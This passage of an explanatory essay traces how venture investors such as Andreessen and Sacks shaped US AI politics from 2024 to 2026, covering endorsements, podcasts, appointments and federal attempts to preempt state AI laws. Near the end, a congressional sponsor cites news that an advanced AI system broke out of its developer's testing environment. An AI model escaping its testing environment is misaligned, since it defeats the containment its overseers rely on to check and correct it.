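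They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who did not, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". They also wrote that Little Tech had stayed out of politics for their whole careers, though Andreessen himself had not. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* lists five Democratic presidential candidates he had supported, from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and describes his politics as "always" Democratic. The list omits 2012, when he and David Sacks backed the Republican Mitt Romney, as The New York Review of Books noted.

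A startup and the fund that owns part of it usually want the same thing on the cost of regulation. Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at the firm, told Lawfare that compliance costs affect large and small companies differently. He said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that some companies the firm invests in do not have a general counsel. A rule that costs $1 million a year to follow would take a fifth of a startup's $5 million budget, but less than 0.001 percent of Meta's revenue.

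When a large company buys a startup, the fund and the founders who sell make money, but the remaining startups have to compete with an even larger company. Andreessen Horowitz turned $250,000 into about $78 million when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and it also sold its stake in the headset maker Oculus to Facebook. Andreessen sat on Facebook's board during both deals. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* mocks the idea that letting Google or Amazon buy startups is good for Little Tech. A founder who hopes to sell would disagree, but one who hopes to build the next Facebook has reason to be suspicious of that idea.

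The firm also had stakes in leading AI developers. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024) reported that the firm had invested in OpenAI, and in May 2024 it joined a $6 billion investment in Musk's xAI. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would cost those two companies money and affect almost no startups. If the firm spoke only for startups, it should have found such rules fairly easy to accept, yet it kept fighting SB 1047 after Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

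The holding in OpenAI can also count in the firm's favour, because Andreessen attacked Altman's licensing proposal even though his firm would have shared in any benefit to OpenAI. The firm owned shares in companies of every size, and "Little Tech" described only some of them.

### The endorsements

Sacks moved first, hosting a fundraiser for Donald Trump on 6 June with his wife and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya at the couple's San Francisco home. A New York jury had convicted Trump of falsifying business records a week earlier. NBC Connecticut reported ticket prices of $50,000, or $300,000 with extras such as a photograph with Trump, while The Independent's *Trump hauls in $12 million from San Francisco’s conservative crypto bros* gives a top price of $500,000 per couple. The event raised about $12 million, and according to Fox News, Sacks also formally endorsed Trump that evening.

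On 16 July, the day after Trump chose JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) endorsed Trump on their podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*. Horowitz said Trump was the right choice for Little Tech, and apologised on air to his mother. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported that the founders gave three main reasons: taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. They accused Biden's regulators of trying, without legal authority, to crush the cryptocurrency industry, in which their firm had invested heavily. Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, reported that both men planned large donations. Andreessen eventually gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump, according to The Free Press.

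Andreessen called Biden's proposed tax on unrealized gains "the final straw". Biden wanted people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25 percent of their income in tax each year, with unrealized gains counted as income. Andreessen argued that founders who were rich only on paper would have to keep selling shares to pay it, that talented people would go to work for Google instead, and that venture capital would end.

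The Treasury had anticipated part of this problem. Under its published plan, anyone whose easily sold assets made up less than a fifth of their wealth could defer tax on gains in private shares until they sold them, in return for an extra charge. A founder with $150 million in her own startup and $5 million in the bank would have qualified, but an investor with most of his fortune in listed shares would not. The pension schemes and endowments that invest in venture funds would not have owed the tax. Andreessen could fairly object to the extra charge and to the difficulty of valuing private companies, but he exaggerated when he predicted that firms like his would cease to exist.

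On AI, he said Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil cartel. The order required developers to report very large training runs but did not restrict who could carry them out. The Republican Party had already promised in its platform to repeal the order, which it said "hinders innovation and imposes Radical Leftwing Ideas", and to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (quoted in McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*). Trump had also promised the repeal at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, so the investors' 2024 donations did not secure that promise. He repealed the order on his first day in office.

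Trump and Vance did not share the founders' whole agenda. The founders wanted more skilled immigrants, but Trump had restricted visas for them in his first term. They also wanted regulators to let large companies buy startups, but Vance had praised Lina Khan, the Biden official best known for opposing such purchases. The founders' promise to judge politicians on one issue was hard to keep because that issue included taxes, banking, immigration and antitrust, and they still had to decide which of these mattered most.

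### Investors for Harris

Biden left the race five days after the endorsement, and Kamala Harris replaced him. She had known Silicon Valley's donors since her time as San Francisco's district attorney. Within two weeks, more than 100 venture capitalists had pledged to vote for her under the name VCs for Kamala. They included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI. That summer, The New York Review of Books judged that Trump's supporters were still a minority among the technology elite.

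Harris's supporters included AI enthusiasts such as Hoffman and Khosla, so backing her did not imply wanting AI to slow down. Khosla had argued with Andreessen on X in March about whether companies should publish their most powerful models, and compared publishing them to publishing the plans of the Manhattan Project. Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor behind AI safety work, gave tens of millions of dollars to groups supporting Democrats in 2024, far more than Andreessen gave to Trump's side. Moskovitz had been a major Democratic donor since 2016, so AI was probably not his main reason for giving.

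Even Horowitz hedged in October, when he told employees that he and his wife would make a significant donation to groups supporting Harris, an old friend of theirs, although the firm's view of Biden's policies had not changed. The friendship had nothing to do with startups, so the donation fit poorly with the promise he had signed in July.

### What Biden's officials are supposed to have said

Andreessen's most dramatic reason for supporting Trump is a story about meetings in Washington in May 2024. On the July podcast, he said he and Horowitz had warned White House officials that regulating AI as a technology, instead of its uses, could mean banning kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, who claimed to be quoting "verbatim", an official replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and would do the same to any mathematics it thought was "leading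 in a bad direction".

After the election, Marc Andreessen told Joe Rogan that his meetings with Biden administration officials about AI were the most alarming he had ever attended (Grabien, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*). He said the officials planned "full government control" of a few large companies and had told him not to bother with startups. In December, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that they had said "don't fund AI startups" (TechCrunch, 2024).

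Andreessen's accounts agree on the main points but differ on important details. In Hetzner's report of the July podcast, Andreessen himself predicts that the executive order will create the cartel, and he wonders aloud whether officials understand this. By the winter he was describing the cartel as a plan that officials had told him about in person. His account of the physics remark also changed. In a January 2025 interview with The New York Times, quoted by Mind Matters, he said the officials had told him only that they would classify mathematics or AI "if we need to", which is much milder than threatening to end any research they disliked.

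Weiss asked Altman about Andreessen's story on the same podcast. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that he and other companies had met with the administration but that nobody had proposed limiting AI to a few firms, and he doubted the administration was competent enough to do it. However, Altman had not attended Andreessen's meetings, and his company would have been one of the favoured firms.

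Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, responded in March 2025, after Ezra Klein played him a recording of the claim on the New York Times podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about startups and competition. He did not directly say whether anyone had spoken the words Andreessen reported. Instead he pointed to the executive order's long section on competition and to officials' conclusion in July 2024 that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. He also denied that large companies had asked for the requirement to share their safety tests, and said some were unhappy about it.

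The published policies are the best evidence available, and they contradict the idea of a settled plan to abolish AI startups, though they can't show what an official said in private or might have wanted in a second Biden term. Someone may well have mentioned nuclear secrecy, since Congress passed a law in 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anybody discovered it. Klein plausibly suggested that the rest came from the view, held by some people who worry about AI safety, that governments will eventually have to control the most powerful models and stop their weights from circulating. A listener who had just invested in companies that publish weights could hear that as a threat to all of them.

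TechCrunch noted that nobody knew which officials were there or how they would remember the conversation. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the July podcast, in which the founders say they met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, but that does not establish who made the remarks. Techdirt argues that the founders' real grievance was that Biden would not meet them, while Trump did.

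Buchanan is not a neutral witness either, since he was defending his own work. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) also reports that he had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Accelerationists still use the story. When the clip from Weiss's podcast circulated again in March 2026, Sacks posted "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Some of them had, but their later jobs are not evidence of what anyone told Andreessen in May 2024.

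### The podcasts

Sacks and Palihapitiya host *All-In* with two other investors, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg. The four interviewed Trump two weeks after the fundraiser, so two of his four interviewers had just raised money for him. Trump said on the programme that foreign students should automatically receive a green card when they graduate from an American college, which is close to what Andreessen and Horowitz soon asked for. His campaign retreated from the idea within a day.

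*All-In* is popular with current and aspiring founders and investors. The hosts argue with each other, and Calacanis was much less enthusiastic about Trump than Sacks was. But people they criticise can reply on the programme only if the hosts invite them. Anyone can check a quotation by replaying the episode, but the hosts' investments are much harder to check because private companies rarely publish a full list of their owners.

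Rogan reaches people who have never thought about venture capital. His YouTube channel had roughly 18 million subscribers in late 2024, and his three-hour conversation with Trump that October drew tens of millions of views before the election. He has no fund to promote and often says when something is new to him, which makes him an agreeable host but leaves him poorly placed to challenge a specialist. When Andreessen described the May meetings, nobody else in the studio had attended them or knew the policy well. Buchanan responded more than three months later, on a podcast with a different audience.

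A long, relaxed interview can also hurt the guest, who may say things a press officer would have cut from an essay. Andreessen returned to Rogan's show in May 2026 and said a bot was easier to work with than a graphic designer because it does not get annoyed at changes and "never files HR complaints". He also described programmers who barely slept because they could not bear to leave their AI agents idle, and called them ecstatic. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected angry reactions from a software developer, a Democratic congressman and the conservative commentator James Lindsay.

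Some hosts have financial ties to their guests. The Free Press, where Weiss interviewed Andreessen, told its readers that he and his wife were early investors in it. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded the Conversations with Tyler episode *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* in January 2024 at a conference held by Andreessen's firm. Both outlets disclosed these connections, which don't prove that the questions were soft.

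### The private chats

The least visible conversations took place on Signal and WhatsApp. Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025) traces them to the spring of 2020, when Sriram Krishnan, later a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, started a WhatsApp group called "Build" for about a dozen Silicon Valley figures. Within a year there were dozens of groups, on subjects from design to AI. The entrepreneur Erik Torenberg set up others, including more political ones on Signal. Andreessen wrote in so many groups that one member guessed he spent half his life in them.

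At first, members mostly discussed problems at work, such as employees who wanted their bosses to take positions on race or gender. A group that mixed technologists with liberal and conservative writers broke up in 2021, after several of the writers criticised laws against teaching critical race theory. In May 2022, Andreessen asked the writer Richard Hanania for "a chat of smart right-wing people". Hanania assembled one but said he left a year later because members did not want to hear that Trump's claims of a stolen election were false. A friend of Andreessen told Semafor that Hanania was the one whose politics had changed. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo described the chats as an investment of his time "to radicalize tech elites".

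In the summer of 2024, Torenberg founded Chatham House, a Signal group that grew to about 300 members, including the Democratic analyst David Shor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Torenberg wanted left and right to argue with each other, but two conservative members saw the group as a way to win hesitant centrists over to Trump. In April 2025, when members were divided over Trump's tariffs, Sacks called the group "worthless", saying its loudest members hated Trump, and asked Torenberg for a new one "with just smart people".

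Only members could reply in the chats, and they could set their messages to vanish in as little as 30 seconds. Ben Smith, who wrote the article, spoke to about 20 participants but saw only a few recent texts. He concluded that the chats were "the single most important place" where Silicon Valley's alliance with Trump took shape. He may be right, but nobody can check this against the messages, and people who spend hours a day in a chat are likely to think it matters. The investors also publicly gave reasons for changing sides, such as taxes and cryptocurrency regulation, and might have done so without the chats. The evidence on AI is even weaker, since Smith reports that there was a group on the subject but nothing its members said.

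His article does establish who knew whom. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer who belonged to one of the groups for a time, said that when several investors and writers posted the same opinion on X in one week, they had not reached it separately, as an outsider might have assumed: "It's a small group of people who talk to each other". He added that the same thing was happening on the other side, and Smith also mentions liberals who coordinate on Signal.

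Andreessen compared the chats to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents passed around by hand, and said censorship on social media had made the chats necessary. Soviet dissidents risked prison, a much harsher penalty than the boycotts and angry employees that people in his position could face. He also had influence that most dissidents lacked, since he sat on the board of Meta, which owned WhatsApp.

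### A venture firm as a publisher

Andreessen Horowitz has long preferred to speak to the public directly. It launched an online magazine, Future, in 2021 and dropped it the next year. In April 2025 it hired Torenberg and bought his podcast network. He leads its New Media team, which makes the firm's own programmes and helps the founders it backs to publicise their companies. The page on the firm's website where Andreessen and Horowitz posted their agenda now links to newsletters, a podcast network and a New Media section.

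The newsletters and podcasts mainly attract founders, engineers and other investors, some of whom the firm would like to fund or hire. The firm also uses them to promote its political views. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, the firm's staff explain how the agenda came about, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, gives "a ton of credit" to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future*, a repeat of an episode of the firm's podcast, describes the show as a discussion of technology "with the people building it", but Sacks was in charge of federal AI policy when he appeared.

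By 2026 the firm was also rebroadcasting interviews from TBPN, a daily technology talk show. The episodes that accompany a16z's *Ben Thompson* include TBPN conversations with Horowitz and with two of his colleagues. A listener who comes across the same interview in both places may think that two outlets each took an interest in the guest. Some of the selection goes beyond self-promotion, as Thompson's episode is about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

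It is clear who owns these programmes, and the recordings stay online for critics to quote. But critics seldom appear on them, and the firm decides which questions its partners face. Readers can comment under a newsletter, but most podcast listeners will not see their objections.

### The appointments

Andreessen told Weiss that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida. On 5 December 2024 Trump announced that Sacks would take a new position as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and would also lead PCAST, the president's science council. The Senate did not have to confirm him.

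Sacks became a special government employee, which let him work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping his job at his venture firm, Craft Ventures. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) explained in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that he did not have to sell his investments or disclose them publicly, but did have to stay out of matters that could affect them. Almost any important decision about AI could affect the investments of someone who invests across the technology industry.

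On 22 December Trump named Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI, to work closely with Sacks. Krishnan had left Andreessen Horowitz weeks earlier. The right-wing activist Laura Loomer attacked the appointment within a day because he had urged the government to remove per-country limits on green cards for skilled workers. Musk and other technologists defended skilled immigration, many of Trump's longtime supporters were furious, and the two sides of his coalition fought about it on X over Christmas.

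## Investors in government and the fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed his own. He told agencies to reconsider what they had done under Biden's order and gave three officials, including Sacks, 180 days to write an AI action plan.

Trump had promised the repeal before the investors endorsed him, but their influence on later policies is harder to judge. An official text may resemble an investor's writing because the official borrowed from it, because both borrowed from someone else, or because the official was already an investor.

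### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. Britain had called the first meeting in the series, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the speech highlighted a growing three-way split over AI. The Trump administration wanted few rules, European governments wanted more, and China was building up its industry with state support. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

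Parts of the speech closely resemble Andreessen's writing. In another transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance argues that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and promises "big tech, little tech and all other developers" a level playing field. He also advises governments to check whether safety rules requested by a huge company would help the public or the company. Andreessen had made that argument in 2023, when he compared supporters of AI regulation to Baptists and bootleggers, and his firm had published *The Little Tech Agenda* seven months before the speech.

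Vance probably got the phrase "little tech" from investors, since few other people used it. But he had been an investor himself, and Andreessen had invested in the venture fund that Vance co-founded before entering politics. At a Senate hearing four days before Trump chose him as running mate, Vance had already warned that the largest AI companies might want safety laws for their own protection. His use of the phrase is good evidence that he associated with investors, but much weaker evidence that any of them changed his mind.

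### The ten-year moratorium

Investors and large technology companies wanted more from Washington than the repeal of one order. By 2025 most of the rules that worried them came from the states, and only Congress could clearly preempt those rules, meaning override them with federal law.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But a budget bill may only contain provisions that affect federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that a state would have to suspend its AI laws to receive part of a new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure.

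Sacks publicly defended the moratorium, which contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. In a New York Times opinion article, Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked Congress to make AI companies disclose their safety practices instead. Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and one of its senators, Republican Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for artists and children. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole moratorium.

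The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to delete the moratorium clause. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted for deletion once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the moratorium's backers had failed to hold a majority in a Senate their own party controlled, though they soon tried again.

### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan. Trump presented it at a Washington summit hosted by Sacks's podcast *All-In* and the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with politicians. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025), the plan urged agencies not to send money to states with "burdensome AI regulations", a term it did not define, but also not to interfere with states' right to pass reasonable laws.

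The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA) calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan's main instructions were for the White House budget office to lead a search for federal regulations that hinder AI, and for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan*, described the plan as a deeper break with the Biden administration's focus on safety.

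That spring, the White House had asked the public what the plan should contain. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws, but the plan included only the threat to states' funding. All three also wanted legal protection for training models on copyrighted work, which the plan did not address. These examples are too few for a systematic comparison of the responses with the plan.

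Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, and much more electricity. The plan included measures on all three, and the company praised it. This overlap alone does not show that Anthropic helped write the plan.

The section on open models is similarly ambiguous. It encourages companies to publish models, partly because startups and academics need them, an argument Andreessen Horowitz had made to the House of Lords. But Biden's officials had declined to restrict such models in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, which gave American officials a new reason to want American ones.

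The best evidence of investors' influence on the plan is who produced it, since these men already held the investors' views and did not need to be lobbied. Sacks signed it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and a former chief of staff to Peter Thiel. Sriram Krishnan, who had left Andreessen Horowitz a few months earlier, also worked on it.

### "A sophisticated regulatory capture strategy"

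On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its policy work, published an essay comparing AI to a "mysterious creature" and admitting he was afraid of it. Sacks answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

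Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He said the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. Sacks had portrayed Anthropic as hostile to the administration, so Amodei also mentioned a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million and the company's praise for the Action Plan.

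Sacks's claim about the state laws is wrong. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies and opposes many state AI laws, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 passed. Many state bills concern matters such as faked images or chatbots for children, and Anthropic was hardly the main force behind those. The law that accelerationists disliked most was Colorado's, which passed in 2024.

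SB 53 does not protect Anthropic from small startups, but it could help Anthropic against companies its own size. Anthropic already published safety policies, so it had to change little to comply, while a rival such as xAI had more catching up to do. But this advantage was small, and by supporting the law Anthropic also accepted new ways for the state to fine it. Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, offered no evidence that Clark and Amodei did not believe what they said about the danger. Amodei had been writing about the safety of AI systems since 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic.

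### Sacks's investments

In 2025 the White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, that let him make policy while keeping some investments that the policy could affect. The White House can grant such a waiver if it judges an official's financial interest too small to affect his work. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, at least $85 million of which was his.

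In November 2025 The New York Times reported that David Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classified hundreds of these companies as hardware or software businesses, even though they advertised themselves as AI companies. The newspaper also reported that the podcast *All-In* had asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to events around the July summit, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had intervened so that the podcast would not be the only host.

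Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and accused the reporters of moving to a new allegation whenever he disproved an old one. His spokeswoman said that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, that he had followed the rules, and that public service had cost him money.

He may have been right about all of that. The reporters showed that policies he favoured could help companies he partly owned, but not that he chose the policies for that reason, and he had held the same opinions before he had any power. The waivers leave a different problem, because rules written for an official who owns shares in a single contractor do not suit an investor whose holdings cover most of an industry. Suppose an official has $250,000 in each of 400 AI startups, and a policy raises the value of all of them by 5 percent. He gains only $12,500 on any one company, which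 looks too small to influence anyone, but $5 million altogether.

### Executive Order 14365

The next attempt at preemption began on 18 November 2025, when Trump asked Republicans to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, or to pass it separately. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that he complained of "overregulation by the States" and that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering the idea. The next day, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating preemption language. It did not win enough support, and Congress passed the defence bill without it.

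On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told agencies to attack state AI laws indirectly, through lawsuits, federal funding and existing federal statutes, until Congress adopted a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Federal Register, 2025).

Each of the order's six operative sections, from the lawsuits to the proposal for Congress, gives a role to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post Sacks held. To justify the order, Trump wrote in its opening section that differing state rules were especially hard on "start-ups" and that some states were unlawfully regulating beyond their borders. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer had made both points against SB 1047, but they are standard arguments for any national industry, and a White House lawyer could have thought of them independently.

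The agencies made uneven progress. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing the state laws it considered "onerous". Several other parts of the order depended on that list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covered the rest of the effort up to late November 2026.

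| Who | What the order required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | A task force to challenge state AI laws in court | A suit against Colorado, which rewrote its law before any court ruled |
| Commerce Department | A list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department | No broadband money, beyond the cost of building networks, for states on the list | No list to apply when the deadline passed |
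| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure rule, within 90 days of the list | Could not start on schedule without the list |
| Federal Trade Commission | A statement on when consumer law overrides state AI laws, within 90 days | A proposed statement in July 2026 |
| Sacks and Kratsios | A proposal for Congress | A White House framework in March 2026 |

The Trade Commission's task relied on an ambitious legal theory. Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving customers. Under this theory, a state that makes an AI company change a model's "truthful outputs" is forcing it to deceive people, so federal law overrides the state's. Trump's example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. A program that ranks job applicants by comparing them with the employer's past hires may rank women lower if past managers preferred men, and Colorado's law was meant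 to make companies take care to prevent this. But an employer that corrects such a ranking doesn't deceive anyone, because the ranking is a recommendation.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to override state laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the broadband money, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

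Even so, the threats had some effect. MultiState reported that Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills because they feared for their broadband funding. Colorado replaced its law with one based mainly on notifying people, although Governor Jared Polis had disliked the original since he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it. But the order did not stop legislators in most of the country. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

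### Why Republicans objected

Some of the strongest resistance came from Trump's own party. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. When Trump signed his December order, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis replied that "an executive order can't block states". Steve Bannon complained that the administration was alienating Trump's base and called the order "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

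The governors were unwilling to let Congress cancel state AI laws and offer nothing in return, because several of them had signed such laws themselves and Republicans have argued for decades that Washington should leave more decisions to the states.

Populists such as Bannon also distrusted the companies. Many conservatives believed that social media firms had spent years silencing them, and they didn't see why the same firms should now escape state law. Parents' groups worried about chatbots that talk to children about sex or suicide. These voters wanted some control over AI whether or not they believed it could cause human extinction. Andreessen Horowitz spoke for startups, but governors saw that the moratorium would also benefit Google and Meta.

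The Trump administration opposed an AI bill from a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who once worked at Google. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Local issues may have decided that election, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

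The administration made concessions to these critics. In the December order, Trump said the proposal for Congress should not override state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. Sacks promised that officials would not oppose state child safety laws in the meantime.

### The March framework and the new council

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its framework. Biometric Update, a technology news site, reported that the framework would stop states from regulating the development of AI, "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from punishing developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general laws that protect children.

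This division, which gives Washington authority over model development and states authority over some uses, matches the investors' position more closely than anything in Vance's speech. Andreessen Horowitz had argued for it in opposing SB 1047 and had continued to do so since. Other companies wanted the same thing, so the framework cannot be credited to one firm, but the administration had adopted a specific industry demand.

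In the same month, Blackburn drafted a Senate bill that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). The draft also included audits for political bias in AI systems and existing proposals to protect children and artists.

Five days after publishing the framework, Trump named the first 13 members of PCAST, his science and technology council, with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs. The new role suited Sacks, who could work only 130 days a year in his White House post. However, Taylor (2026) still called him the AI and crypto czar in *White House Announces PCAST Members*.

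The members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Among the other members, Michael Dell's company sells computers, Lisa Su's sells chips, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run companies developing nuclear reactors, which AI data centres may need for electricity. David Friedberg hosts *All-In* with Sacks, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an early Andreessen Horowitz investment.

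John Martinis, a physicist, is the only university scientist on the council. Trump's first council had eight university scientists among its 15 members, as Taylor notes, and only two chief executives. The initial appointees included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, though Trump may appoint up to 11 more members. The initial members know what a technology company needs from the government, but nearly all of them would lose money if AI development slowed, and none of them mainly studied the risks.

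### A bargain in the House

On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would give the industry preemption of state laws in exchange for federal regulation. Kelley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. On 2 June, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, so his administration no longer treated safety testing as just a needless burden.

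The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. They would also have had to admit licensed auditors every six months. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), violations could cost $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws on frontier models, which share several of its ideas.

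*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that two trade associations for software and technology companies supported the draft bill, while unions and consumer groups objected to its preemption of state AI laws. The Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". Industry groups also had objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

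Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. By mid-September, 11 bills on subjects such as research had passed a House committee, but none had reached the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. In a press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

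The new bill is narrower on state laws and much tougher on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that states could not place new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary mentions no expiry date. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Andreessen Horowitz had fought SB 1047 partly because it could block a release, and two years later Republicans in Congress were sponsoring a bill that would give the federal government that power.

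The July bill also uses a different size test, under which a company would face the main duties if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill would cover a startup that had $100 million in annual revenue and had spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI, while the June draft would have spared that startup its heaviest duties. This gave investors who had said that safety laws would reach well-funded startups a better example than SB 1047.

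### One rule or fifty

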